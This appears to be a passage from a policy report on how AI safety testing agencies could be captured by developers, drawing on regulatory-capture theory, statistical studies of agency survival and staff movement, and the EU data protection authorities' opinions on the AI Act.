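Companies can also influence an agency without offering it anything. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner (2010) describes how they can do so by sending it too much information. American administrative law does little to limit what participants send to an agency, and they have reason to send too much. In a shorter version of the article, Wagner (2011) adds that decisions become obscure to all but the best-informed insiders. The agency may comply with every rule on openness and still leave the public unable to follow the argument.

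A developer could overwhelm an AI safety agency by answering a question about one safeguard with thousands of pages of test logs. If the agency has four people to read what forty people at the developer wrote, it will probably rely on the developer's summary. A developer might also send the same pages just to be thorough. Wagner blames Congress and the courts for failing to require any filtering. An agency could require it by setting a page limit and specifying the format of the results.

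Legal scholar James Kwak described "cultural capture" in a chapter of Carpenter and Moss's book on regulatory capture. Regulators may come to share an industry's views because they identify with its people, see them as higher status, or belong to the same social circles. This can happen without any official being dishonest, and rules against bribery and against taking industry jobs after leaving government do little to prevent it.

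AI testing seems susceptible to this kind of influence, since testers and developers often have the same training and admire the same research. It is less obvious how the influence would change an agency's priorities. Many people in AI companies worry about catastrophic risks, so testers who absorb their views might worry more about those risks and become less interested in problems such as discrimination. This would still be capture if the companies' influence led the agency to neglect a subject that the public interest required it to cover. Shared beliefs can also be correct, which makes Kwak's theory hard to test.

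### Whether weak powers protect an institute

Some people might expect a technical institute to escape capture because it has no binding powers. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, a company will pay less to prevent an unfavourable report if it has less to lose from one. If a bad result leads to no fine or ban, the company's stake might be £1 million rather than £10 million, and the reward needed for disclosure would fall from £4 million to £400,000.

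This argument works for jobs and gifts but much less well for access to models. Suppose that early access to a developer's next model is worth £6 million to the institute, because its testers would have little to do without it, and costs the developer only £500,000 to provide. Each pound the developer spends then gives the institute £12 of value. If the developer makes access conditional on silence, the institute will gain from disclosure only if disclosure is worth more than £6 million to it, whether the developer has £10 million or £1 million at stake. Weak powers reduce the developer's motive to capture the institute, but they also leave it an unusually cheap way to do so.

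Voluntary access therefore lets each company veto tests of its own unreleased models. But a developer that refuses access after one bad report may embarrass itself or persuade legislators to make access compulsory. The institute can also test the model after release, though that is too late to keep a flaw from reaching the public. A developer's threat to refuse access is most convincing when no law requiring access is likely and the public never learns why the testing stopped.

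With a legal right of access, the institute would no longer depend on developers to grant access as a favour. Developers would still have a fairly small stake in its reports if it could not block releases. A power to block releases would raise that stake, and with it the developers' incentive to influence the institute. The two powers therefore have opposite effects on capture, and legislators need not grant them together.

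Limits on authority can still be useful when legislators distrust the agency. In a companion paper on regulatory institutions, Laffont and Tirole (1988) compare two mandates for a regulator who may side with the industry. The better mandate depends on how much damage collusion would do and on how well outside groups can challenge proposed rules at a hearing. An institute that tests unreleased models in secret gives outsiders little chance to do so.

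### Whether a wider remit dilutes influence

An agency that deals with many industries may be harder for any one of them to control. Stigler observed that regulation gives powerful outsiders a voice in an industry's affairs. For instance, regulators gave television channels to many small communities, although a different allocation would have earned broadcasters more. If an AI safety agency also dealt with hospitals, banks and schools, those sectors might object when it was lenient with a developer whose faulty model they had to use.

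But the agency would still depend on the same few developers for models to test. Competing interest groups may also fail to offset each other's influence. In one version of Laffont and Tirole's model, a factory pollutes its neighbourhood, and Congress orders less output when it doesn't know the factory's costs. If the agency stays silent about those costs, the company sometimes gains by keeping more profit, and environmentalists sometimes gain from lower pollution. When the factory is too important to close, better-organised environmentalists raise the company's profit. An AI agency might similarly face a developer that wants a weak safeguard kept quiet and campaigners who want a reassuring result suppressed, which would leave legislators knowing less about both.

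A wider remit can also make it less clear how to judge the agency, since no laboratory can check its opinions on political matters. In *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture*, Shapiro regards the BP oil spill as a fairly clear case of capture, because regulators failed abjectly to protect the public and industry had considerable influence. He finds capture harder to identify when an agency has merely adopted policies that companies favour.

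The blurring also weakens Laffont and Tirole's remedy. In their model, the legislature can reward disclosure because it can recognise the evidence. For claims that nobody can prove, they find that tolerating some side payments may be best.

How mandate expansion affects capture therefore depends largely on the kind of subject an agency adds. New technical subjects, such as tests of medical or banking uses of AI, bring in more interested parties without making the standard less clear, while political subjects also give the agency more ways to excuse a favour. Both kinds let companies send the agency more material, so the problem Wagner describes gets worse unless the staff grows too.

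### Competing private regulators

Some researchers would avoid relying on a single agency by creating several private regulators. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators to achieve them, and make companies buy services from one of these regulators. They want to solve two problems at once: governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, and industry standards leave choices about values to people whom voters can't remove. Clark works for Anthropic, so he has an interest in how the government regulates AI developers.

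*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses an evolutionary game to test how a government should pay such regulators. In this kind of model, players try strategies and tend to copy whoever is doing better. This one has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies. A thorough regulator gives up 1 unit of profit to detect unsafe development 60 per cent of the time, while a cheap one never detects it. Each company chooses to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it sees that its regulator is thorough. Unsafe companies develop AI faster but risk a disaster, and a regulator that catches one slows it to half the speed of a safe company.

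The researchers compared two ways of paying regulators. A "bounty" rewards a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A "vigilant" payment goes to every regulator, but the government takes it back from any regulator that missed unsafe behaviour. With a payment of 1.2 units, their formulas give regulators the following profits.

| Companies' behaviour | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, cheap regulator | Vigilant, thorough regulator | Vigilant, cheap regulator |
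|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is thorough | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |

Bounties failed because companies behaved well in front of a thorough regulator, which then had nobody to catch and no income. Regulators stopped investing in good tests, and companies became unsafe again. Vigilant payments made thoroughness profitable when companies responded to it, so safety improved where companies would otherwise have taken risks that society did not want. The improvement was incomplete because, when all companies were safe, regulators that spent little on testing earned more and became common, which let unsafe behaviour return. Thorough regulators also lost money and stopped testing thoroughly when companies were unsafe regardless of oversight.

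Bova and colleagues count this last failure partly as an advantage. A government regulator with the same detection rate, which they assume would always be thorough, removed more of the unwanted risk. But it also slowed companies in cases where the benefits of speed outweighed the danger, and where private regulators had mostly stopped trying. The case for a market depends on how large the dangers are. When the researchers added harm to outsiders equal to 20 per cent of the benefits of getting AI sooner, excessive regulation mattered much less. These results come from assumed numbers, not the behaviour of real companies.

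The model also leaves out collusion. Bova and colleagues argue informally that a company would find it hard to collude with many regulators whose responsibilities overlap. But they also expect companies to pay more to regulators they hope will evaluate them favourably, and they warn that these rewards could outweigh anything the government offers.

Judging by their numbers, this could happen easily. A thorough regulator earns only 0.2 units more than a cheap one when companies respond to thoroughness, while the prize for winning the race, averaged over its length, is 100 units. If both figures are in the same currency and regulators value each pound of favours at 40p, a company could persuade one to stop looking by spending just over 0.5 units on favours. A larger payment for vigilance would raise this price, but it would also encourage regulation where the dangers are small.

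Vigilant payments also require the government to find what private regulators have missed. To do so, it would need a public body that could test frontier models independently, and companies would have reason to influence that body too.

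## Statistical studies of agency independence, survival and staff movement

Theories of agency growth and capture rely heavily on examples, and an author can usually find an agency that fits. Researchers who compare dozens or hundreds of agencies have less freedom to pick their cases, but they need something they can count, such as whether an agency still exists, what its statute says or where its staff went next. None of these is quite the same as mandate expansion or capture.

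### How long agencies last

*Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (Kaufman, 1976) compared the organisations inside American executive departments in 1923 with those that existed in 1973. Only 27 of the original 175, or about 15 per cent, had disappeared, which gives some support to the common assumption that governments never close agencies.

*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) tracked 426 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 251 of them had ended by 1997. The article gives the share as 62 per cent, but 251 of 426 is 59 per cent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

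Much of the gap probably comes from how Kaufman drew up his lists. His two snapshots miss every agency that began after 1923 and ended before 1973. If a government set up 100 agencies in 1930 and closed 60 of them by 1960, his method would record 40 births and no deaths. He also left out bodies outside the departments, which may be easier to abolish. Lewis counted an agency as ended if it changed its name, location and functions, even if its staff and some of its work carried on. The periods they studied also differ, and agencies created before 1933 were more often established by statute.

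Governments seldom give up a function when they close an agency, so a high rate of closures is compatible with steady growth in what governments do. After Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, for example, a new Surface Transportation Board took over its remaining work.

Lewis also estimated what affected an agency's risk of ending in a given year. The risk was about 67 per cent higher when the president came from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created, and about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. Agencies that Congress had created by statute faced about half the risk of those that the executive had set up. Similarly, British ministers between 1989 and 2012 tended to close executive agencies that earlier ministers had created, and missing performance targets did not make closure more likely.

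An agency's risk of being closed also depends on its age, though not in the way that older theories predicted. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalysed 398 of these agencies, 57 per cent of which had ended. The risk started low, peaked about five years after creation and then mostly declined, although the fitted models put the peak anywhere from five to twelve years. They argue that a new agency may bungle its work or pursue aims of its own, but politicians find out only through rare events such as scandals. Because closing an agency is expensive and almost impossible to reverse, politicians wait for evidence, and an agency that avoids serious trouble for long enough is fairly safe.

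Both studies exclude advisory commissions and research institutions, the bodies most similar to a technical institute. Lewis's data do include one similar body, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology from 1972 until Congress abolished it in 1995. Republican leaders said the closure would save money, but Carpenter and Lewis report that many Republicans resented what they saw as unwarranted expansion into subjects outside the office's original charter, such as health care. The expansion had attracted little attention while Democrats controlled Congress.

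Staying within a technical remit doesn't guarantee survival either. Lewis recounts how the Bureau of Agricultural Economics angered members of Congress, partly through its forecasts of cotton prices. President Eisenhower's agriculture secretary abolished the bureau and gave its work to two other services.

### How agencies gain and lose purposes

Survival is a poor measure of what an agency does while it exists. Panel studies, which follow the same agencies year after year, are the best way to measure this, but few researchers have used them to study agencies' tasks.

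*Does organizational adaptation really matter?* (Boin, Kofman and colleagues, 2016) comes closest to measuring mandate expansion. It uses the entries for 142 independent American agencies in the government's official handbook from 1933 to 2011, and counts each purpose that appeared or disappeared. On average, an agency added 0.115 purposes a year and removed 0.094, a net gain of about one purpose every 48 years. Forty-two agencies never changed their purposes, while 13 did so at least 20 times.

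By this measure, mandate redirection is much more common than mandate expansion. But the measure is crude. It gives a trivial purpose the same weight as a sweeping one, and it could count a reworded purpose as one loss and one gain. An agency with a broad purpose such as "assess the risks of AI" could also take on many new subjects without any edit to its entry. Agencies supply the information themselves, and the sample leaves out bureaus inside cabinet departments, including the one that houses CAISI.

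Adding or dropping purposes had no clear effect on survival, but the timing of the change mattered. Agencies that changed their mission in the year before Congress passed a law affecting them were about seven times as likely to end in a given year. Those that did so in the two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual risk. This fits Wilson's view that new tasks can be risky for agencies, at least when agencies take them on before anyone tells them to.

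These estimates rest on few cases, since only about 50 of the 4,885 yearly observations had a change in the year before a law. Cause and effect may also run the other way, because an agency already in trouble has a reason to reinvent itself and legislators have a reason to intervene.

Nobody appears to have made a comparable count for EU agencies. A researcher could do so by comparing the versions of each agency's founding law article by article, since the EU publishes every revision. For now, the claim that EU agencies steadily accumulate tasks rests on individual cases.

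### Independence in law and in practice

An agency with a stable remit may still take instructions from ministers or companies. The political scientist Fabrizio Gilardi built a widely used five-part index of formal independence, which measures how well the law protects a regulator from politicians. He adapted it from an index for central banks, published it in 2002, and later applied it to regulators in 17 West European countries and seven sectors.

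| Part of the index | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Head of the agency | A long fixed term, and protection from dismissal over policy |
| Members of the board | The same protections |
| Relations with government and parliament | Few duties to either, and decisions that only a court can overturn |
| Money and organisation | Income from outside the government's budget, and control over staffing |
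| Powers | Sole responsibility for regulating the field |

Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1. Gilardi averages the scores within each part and then averages the five parts. Suppose a regulator scores 0.8 for its head, 0.8 for its board, 0.6 for its relations with politicians, 0.1 for money and 0.7 for powers. Its overall score is a fairly high 0.6, even though a minister can cut its budget at will. Because the five parts have equal weight, high scores in some can hide a low score in another.

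An AI safety agency set up as a technical institute would score 0 on the last part of the index, so its total could never exceed 0.8, even if nobody interfered with its work. The index counts power as part of independence, although greater powers can also invite capture.

Gilardi found that agencies in economic regulation, such as telecoms, had more formal independence than those in social regulation, such as food safety. This finding shows where legislators wrote protections into law, but not whether the protections worked.

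In a 2007 article on 16 formally independent regulators in Western Europe, Martino Maggetti tested whether legal independence is sufficient or necessary for independence in practice. He used a survey to gauge how independent each agency was in practice, both from politicians and from the companies it regulated. He then applied fuzzy-set analysis, which gives each agency a score between 0 and 1 for how far it belongs to a group such as "formally independent" or "independent in practice". If legal independence were sufficient, every agency would score at least as high for practical independence as for legal independence, so an agency with 0.9 in law and 0.4 in practice would be evidence against sufficiency. An agency with 0.3 in law and 0.8 in practice would be evidence that legal independence is not necessary.

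Maggetti concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. The agency's age also mattered, as did its links with similar agencies abroad and the number of political actors who could block a decision. Formal independence may be insufficient because a minister can appoint a sympathetic head whom the law then protects from dismissal, and an agency that needs a company's data may defer to the company whatever its statute says. It may be unnecessary because an old agency can have a reputation that politicians hesitate to attack, and politicians will struggle to punish an agency if many of them must agree before acting. Colleagues abroad can also supply expertise that the agency would otherwise have to get from industry.

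With 16 agencies, a few doubtful scores could change the result, and officials may overstate their own independence in a survey. The finding about age shares a weakness with Kaufman's lists because old agencies are the ones that survived. Perhaps politicians never objected to them much, so age may reflect their past relations with politicians more than what protects them now.

### What happens when officials join the industry

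The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between government and the companies it oversees. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) summarises a count of 6,430 directors and executives at America's 500 largest listed companies. Of these, 495 had previously worked in government, and 128 of the 495 had stayed in the same sector. Many came from the military and the Federal Reserve, and few or none from the Federal Aviation Administration. The count covers only senior people at very large companies, and it can't show whether anyone behaved differently while in office.

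To study staff movement, researchers have to connect an official's decisions with the official's later career. They usually ask whether officials seek favour with future employers or build expertise to impress them, because the two explanations predict different results.

| What researchers can check | If officials seek favour | If officials build expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets lenient treatment | Companies that might hire them | Nobody in particular |
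| What happens when companies stop hiring | Leniency fades | No leniency to fade |
| Whom companies hire | Often the lenient officials | Often the strict or skilled ones |
| Quality of decisions that benefit a later employer | Worse than usual | About the same |

In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over a million American patent applications from 2001 to 2015 to the examiners who judged them and the jobs those examiners took after leaving the patent office. The employers were mostly law firms that file applications for inventors. Examiners granted patents 12.6 to 17.6 per cent more often to firms that later hired them, a difference of 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points.

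Tabakovic and Wollmann compared the same examiner's decisions across firms and the same firm's results across examiners, to account for examiners who are generous to everyone and firms that file better applications. The patent office also assigns applications almost at random within each specialist unit, so examiners had little chance to pick easy cases from a favoured firm.

An examiner might still have come to admire a firm's work, granted its patents for that reason and then applied for a job there. Several further results make this less likely:

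- Other firms in the same postal district as the later employer also did better, by 6.2 to 11 per cent.
- Examiners who left were more generous to firms near their old universities, which they had attended before they judged any applications. Examiners who stayed at the patent office were not.
- The favouritism was weaker in years when firms hired few examiners.
- Patents granted to a later employer received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from other patents, a common though rough sign of lower quality.

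Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their findings do not prove explicit deals, because unspoken understandings or social norms would produce the same pattern. They also cannot say whether the patent office would do better if it stopped examiners from joining these firms, since the prospect of a better-paid job may attract capable people and make them work harder.

*Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) studied trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets. A summary, *Revolving Door and SEC's Enforcement Outcomes*, gives the sample as 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC had been more aggressive in referring cases to the Justice Department or naming chief executives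 as defendants, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012), which covered an early draft. Most of the evidence fitted the idea that lawyers were building expertise, though some suggested that they were seeking favour.

The main weakness is that the study starts when a case reaches court. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, points out in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC* that former and current SEC staff were in contact long before that stage. If a lawyer quietly dropped six of ten investigations and prosecuted the other four fiercely, the data would include only those four, and the lawyer would look tough. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that the result does not concern particular defendants, so a generally strict lawyer could still have spared one.

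*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi, 2014) used published CVs to trace the careers of American bank regulators. More of them left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that regulators trade leniency for jobs. It fits better with the idea that banks hire former regulators because strict rules are difficult to understand. But the study has a similar limit, because it compares flows of staff across states and over time and so can't show how any one official treated a later employer. The explanation also suggests a different bias, since officials who earn more by understanding complicated rules have some reason to favour them.

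These findings can all be true. The same official could be strict with most companies and lenient with one, and the three jobs differ in how much outsiders can see. A lawyer who publicly wins a large case shows every firm in the business her skill. A patent examiner deals mainly with the firm that filed the application, and supervisors usually approve the decision with little scrutiny. Senior staff may differ again. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on SEC staff inconclusive. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog, they are also concerned that the careers of the agency's division heads may bring in cultural biases, much as Kwak's theory of cultural capture would predict.

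### A young agency that tests about five companies

The survival studies probably apply broadly to AI safety agencies. Britain and the United States set theirs up by executive decision rather than by statute, which Lewis found doubled the risk of termination. The agencies are also small, and in the sample of Boin and colleagues, those in the lowest quarter by budget were about three times as likely to end as the rest. If the risk to the British and American agencies also peaks at five years, it would be greatest around late 2028. But growing concern about AI may protect them, whereas most agencies in these samples had no such protection. A government can also change what a small institute does without ending it.

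Maggetti's results suggest that a founding statute will not be enough on its own to keep an AI safety agency independent. Legislators can't change a new agency's age, but they can fund exchanges of staff and results with similar bodies abroad. These exchanges would also give the agency a source of expertise other than the developers.

The patent study is harder to apply because it compares companies that an official might join with companies that she would not. When only about five companies build frontier models, a tester who wants to work in the industry may see all of them as possible employers. If she is slightly lenient towards all five, comparing how she treats them will not reveal it.

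There are also too few evaluations to detect favouritism reliably. Suppose an institute normally reports no serious flaw in 60 per cent of its tests, but testers raise this to 70 per cent for companies that later hire them, an effect about as large as the one among patent examiners. A study would need roughly 350 evaluations in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. At AISI's first-year rate of 16 models, collecting 700 evaluations would take more than 40 years, during which the models and the tests would change greatly. A finding of no favouritism at an AI safety agency would therefore be very weak evidence that none existed.

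An institute could make itself easier to check by assigning testers to models at random and having a second team judge some of the results without knowing whose model produced them. It could also record which flaws outsiders find after release, and use them as later citations are used for patents. If one tester repeatedly missed serious flaws in one company's models, that would be worth investigating, even with too few cases for a statistical result.

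How much an institute publishes may also affect which of the two explanations applies. If only the developer sees a report, a tester who wants a job can impress only that developer, and her position resembles the patent examiner's. A published report gives her a reason to find what others have missed, because rival developers, universities and other governments can see that she found it.

Restrictions on later employment would be a less targeted remedy. A two-year ban on joining a developer would give testers less reason to do developers favours, but because there are so few companies at the frontier, it would also rule out much of the work that uses testers' most specialised skills. Some of the best candidates would then never join the agency, which would leave it more dependent on what developers say about their own models.

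## Evidence from bodies that must be consulted on draft laws

The EU has long given certain expert bodies a right to be consulted on draft laws, which AISI and CAISI appear to lack. Data protection authorities, which enforce the law on personal information, are probably the closest comparison. They deal with a technology that has spread into every sector, and in 2021 they gave a formal opinion on a draft AI law that would also decide who supervised AI. The European Central Bank (ECB) has a similar right over a narrower subject.

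### What the duty requires

Article 36(4) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a government to consult its national data protection authority while preparing a law, or a regulation based on one, that relates to the processing of personal data. Processing includes almost anything a computer can do with information about an identifiable person. Article 57(1)(c) also gives the authority the task of advising parliament and the government. France's authority, the CNIL, also has a right to be consulted under the country's 1978 data protection law.

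The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how the EU's own institutions use personal data. Article 42 of Regulation 2018/1725 requires the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consult it. On especially important proposals, the Commission may also consult the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities. The two bodies then have up to eight weeks to write a joint opinion. Article 127(4) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) gives the European Central Bank (ECB) its right to be consulted.

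| Body | When lawmakers must ask | Who sees the opinion | If they do not ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| National data protection authorities | A government is preparing a law or regulation that relates to processing personal data | National law decides | The GDPR sets no penalty, so much depends on national courts |
| CNIL | The French government is drafting a bill or decree about personal data | CNIL publishes its opinions on bills | Courts can annul a decree, but a statute is much harder to attack |
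| EDPS | The Commission has adopted a proposal, or is preparing detailed rules, affecting people's rights over their data | The EDPS publishes its opinions | Opponents could ask the EU courts to annul the law for a procedural defect |
| ECB | A proposed EU law, or a national draft in certain areas, is in the bank's "fields of competence" | The ECB publishes its opinions | Courts could annul the law or refuse to apply it |

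None of these opinions is binding. The ECB and the EDPS each respond to dozens of drafts in a typical year, and the CNIL to roughly a hundred, so most opinions are routine.

The EDPS's right to be consulted also applies only once to each law. The Commission must consult the EDPS on its own proposal, but the European Parliament and the member states can then rewrite the text for years without consulting it again. This matters for a fast-moving technology such as AI. The 2021 draft of the AI Act had no separate rules for general-purpose models, and lawmakers added them during the negotiations, long after the formal opinion. The EDPS commented on the later changes in October 2023, but on its own initiative.

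The AI Act's new advisory bodies have a weaker position than the EDPS. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) describes an Advisory Forum of companies, civil society and academics that gives opinions at the request of the Commission or the AI Board, a committee of national representatives. A separate panel of up to 60 independent scientists helps with enforcement. Neither body is a national agency that tests models.

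### What the data protection bodies asked for in 2021

The Commission presented its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021 and asked the EDPB and the EDPS for an opinion the next day. They adopted *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) on 18 June. Besides the draft's effects on personal data, the opinion covered what AI should be allowed to do and who should supervise it.

The two bodies' best-known request was for a ban on AI that recognises people in public places by their face, gait, voice or other features. The draft already banned the police from doing this in real time, with exceptions such as the search for certain suspects. The two bodies thought that ban was far too narrow. A camera system in a railway station has to scan every passenger to find a few suspects, and there is no good way to inform all of them. They argued that identifying protesters later from a recording could deter people from protesting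 as much as identifying them on the spot, and that a private security firm's system posed the same threat as a police one. They also expected the exceptions to justify permanent surveillance, because there would always be enough suspects to look for.

Some of this argument is technical, since testers can measure how many faces a system scans and how quickly it finds a match. Whether finding a missing child justifies scanning a whole station is a political question, and the two bodies answered it for every possible use. They would probably reply that it is a legal question, because European courts require any interference with privacy to be necessary and proportionate, and data protection authorities apply that test every day. This is a reasonable defence, but a technical institute could not use it, because testers have no comparable case law on how much help with a chemical weapon is too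 much.

The EDPB and the EDPS also commented on matters well beyond personal data. They wanted the law to cover harm to groups and to society, and outside assessors to check high-risk systems before sale. They pointed out that the list of high-risk uses left out the setting of insurance premiums. The final Act added life and health insurance to that list.

The table compares their main requests with the draft and with the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

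| Request | Draft of April 2021 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ban recognition of people in public places for any purpose | Bans real-time identification by police, with exceptions | Keeps this ban with narrower exceptions, and restricts later searches of recordings |
| Ban AI that sorts people by ethnicity, gender, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Mostly requires users to tell people about it | Bans inferring race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation, with exceptions, but not gender |
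| Ban AI that infers emotions, except for uses such as health and research | Allows it, with extra duties for police and border uses | Bans it at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Ban all social scoring | Bans certain scoring by or for public authorities | Extends the ban to private companies, but still only for certain harmful scoring |
| Ban AI that predicts whether a person will commit a crime | Allows it as a high-risk use | Bans predictions based solely on profiling or personality |
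| Require outside assessment of high-risk systems | Lets many companies assess themselves | Still lets many companies assess themselves |
| Make data protection authorities the national AI supervisors | Lets each country choose | Lets each country choose, with a stricter rule for police, border and justice uses |
| Make the AI Board independent of the Commission | Has the Commission chair the board | Has a national representative chair it, and gives the Commission no vote |

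Lawmakers moved towards the opinion's position on most of the bans but never went as far as the two bodies wanted. The opinion may have helped, but members of the European Parliament and campaign groups were also pressing for similar bans, and they kept voting and campaigning for three years after it appeared. The request to enlarge the authorities' own role was much less successful.

### Who got the work of supervising AI

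The EDPB and the EDPS argued that data protection authorities already enforced the law on AI systems that used personal data, and so had some of the expertise the new job needed. The two bodies also argued that companies would have only one regulator to deal with when both laws applied. These are good arguments, but the bodies making them would have gained the work. The strategic-advice model predicts that legislators will discount advice from a body with such a stake in the decision.

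The draft had already given data protection authorities two roles before the consultation. One was as possible supervisors of AI used by the police, although governments could choose another body. The two bodies consulted on the draft objected that this alternative might not be independent. The final Act still lets governments choose another body for police, border and justice uses, but only under the conditions that EU law sets for data protection authorities, which include independence. The change therefore protects independent supervision but does not guarantee that data protection authorities will do the supervising.

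The draft also made the EDPS the supervisor of AI used by EU institutions. The two bodies welcomed this but wanted the role explained, and said it would take far more money and staff. They warned that the new role could endanger the EDPS's existing work. Their response probably reflects both the budget-seeking that Niskanen described and the fear of awkward tasks that Wilson described. The EDPS got the role anyway. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists it as both the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, which checks that AI systems comply with the Act, and the notifying authority, which approves the organisations that certify those systems. This clearly expanded the EDPS's mandate, but on the Commission's initiative.

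Data protection authorities kept asking for a national role after the Act had passed. In July 2024 the EDPB recommended that governments make them the market surveillance authorities for high-risk AI and the single points of contact, which deal with the public and other countries. The EDPB could make this recommendation without being consulted. In *AI Act*, an account of the EDPB's statement, the French authority CNIL described itself as among the most advanced on the subject, with its own expert department.

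Governments only partly followed the recommendation. By July 2025, Pinto had found plans from 14 countries, a few of them unofficial. Nine gave their data protection authority a market surveillance role, but only one made it the single point of contact. The Czech Republic, Germany, Italy, Lithuania and Poland gave theirs neither role.

Communications regulators did better than data protection authorities. According to a country-by-country list that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, updated on 17 June 2026, nine countries had named or proposed a communications regulator as their main AI supervisor or single point of contact: Cyprus, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Lithuania, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia and Sweden. Only Luxembourg had proposed its data protection authority for both jobs, although the Dutch data protection authority was due to share a coordinating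 role. The Commission was not legally required to consult communications regulators on the draft AI Act, so regulators did not need a right to be consulted to get the work.

In March 2026, the Commission's list still had only eight of the 27 single points of contact (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) had mapped 30 European countries and found that two thirds spread supervision across existing regulators. A data protection authority may therefore have powers over AI without being the lead supervisor. All 27 EU countries have also listed authorities that protect fundamental rights, often including the data protection authority. These authorities can demand companies' documents about high-risk systems and ask for the systems to be tested.

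Germany and France treated their data protection authorities differently, although the GDPR gives these authorities the same right to be consulted on draft laws. Germany chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy among other things, to supervise AI. In announcing its new role, the agency described itself as an "enabler" for the AI industry as well as a protector of basic rights (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). According to Pinto, an earlier German draft justified leaving out the data protection authorities partly on the grounds that they focused mainly on fundamental rights and that supposed barriers to innovation needed to be removed. The authorities called the plan a "massive weakening of fundamental rights". France planned to have its data protection authority, the CNIL, supervise 15 areas of AI use.

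Pinto contrasts Germany's cautious and demanding data protection authority with France's CNIL, which has a cooperative relationship with businesses. If governments generally gave new work to whichever body was easier on industry, an agency hoping for a larger mandate would have a reason to soften its advice, and companies could benefit without approaching it. But two countries are too few to show that governments do this. Germany also has separate data protection authorities for its federal states, so a government might prefer a single national agency just because it is easier to coordinate.

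### Their opinions on the 2026 amendments

The Commission proposed changes to the AI Act in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The EDPB and the EDPS responded with another joint opinion on 20 January 2026. *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (Pingen, 2026) explains that they accepted the aim of reducing administrative burdens but opposed weaker protection of fundamental rights. They also asked that data protection authorities take part in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI systems under supervision, and that the EDPB become an observer on the AI Board.

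An observer's seat is a modest request compared with supervising AI in every member state. But the two bodies still took positions on broader policy. Reed Smith, a law firm, reports that they opposed the Commission's plan to stop requiring companies to register certain AI systems that the companies themselves have decided are not high-risk. Registration is meant to let outsiders see and question those decisions.

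The amendments became law in July 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists eight changes, including later deadlines for many high-risk systems and a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias. The two data protection bodies had wanted to keep that legal basis narrow. The amendments also expanded the enforcement role of the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. The Commission had drafted the proposal, and control of the first draft probably helped its office more than the right to comment helped the data protection bodies.

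A second proposal in the same package affected the two authorities' existing remit more directly. It would have narrowed the definition of personal data and let the Commission decide when data stripped of identifying details still counts as personal. LexisNexis' *EDPB and EDPS publish joint opinion opposing Digital Omnibus personal data changes* describes their strong opposition to both ideas. A narrower definition would reduce people's protection and leave the authorities with less to supervise. Concern for privacy and a wish to protect their remit would both lead to the same advice, so we can't tell from the opinion which motive mattered more.

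### Where the central bank's right stops

The ECB also gives opinions well beyond monetary policy. Some concern its own position. The European Central Bank (2000) gave an opinion on changing the voting rules in its statute for its main decision-making body, and in its later opinion on the draft EU Constitution, it assumed that the substance of the statute would stay the same. Other opinions concern plainly political subjects, such as those it gave in 2022 and 2023 on special bank taxes proposed by Spain and Italy. Its right to be consulted covers national rules that materially affect the stability of financial institutions, and a large enough tax could do so.

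In the late 1990s the ECB tried to extend this right further. The EU had adopted a regulation that let its anti-fraud office investigate inside EU institutions. In Case C-11/00, the ECB argued that the regulation could not apply to it, partly because nobody had consulted it. It said the investigations would affect its internal organisation, which it regarded as one of its fields of competence. The Commission replied that the duty to consult covered only the substance of the ECB's work, particularly monetary policy.

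In 2003, the European Court of Justice rejected the ECB's argument that it should have been consulted on an anti-fraud law. The court explained that lawmakers must consult the ECB because its specific functions and expertise leave it "particularly well placed to play a useful role" in making the law. Preventing fraud was not one of the ECB's assigned tasks, and the law's effect on its internal organisation did not entitle it to special treatment.

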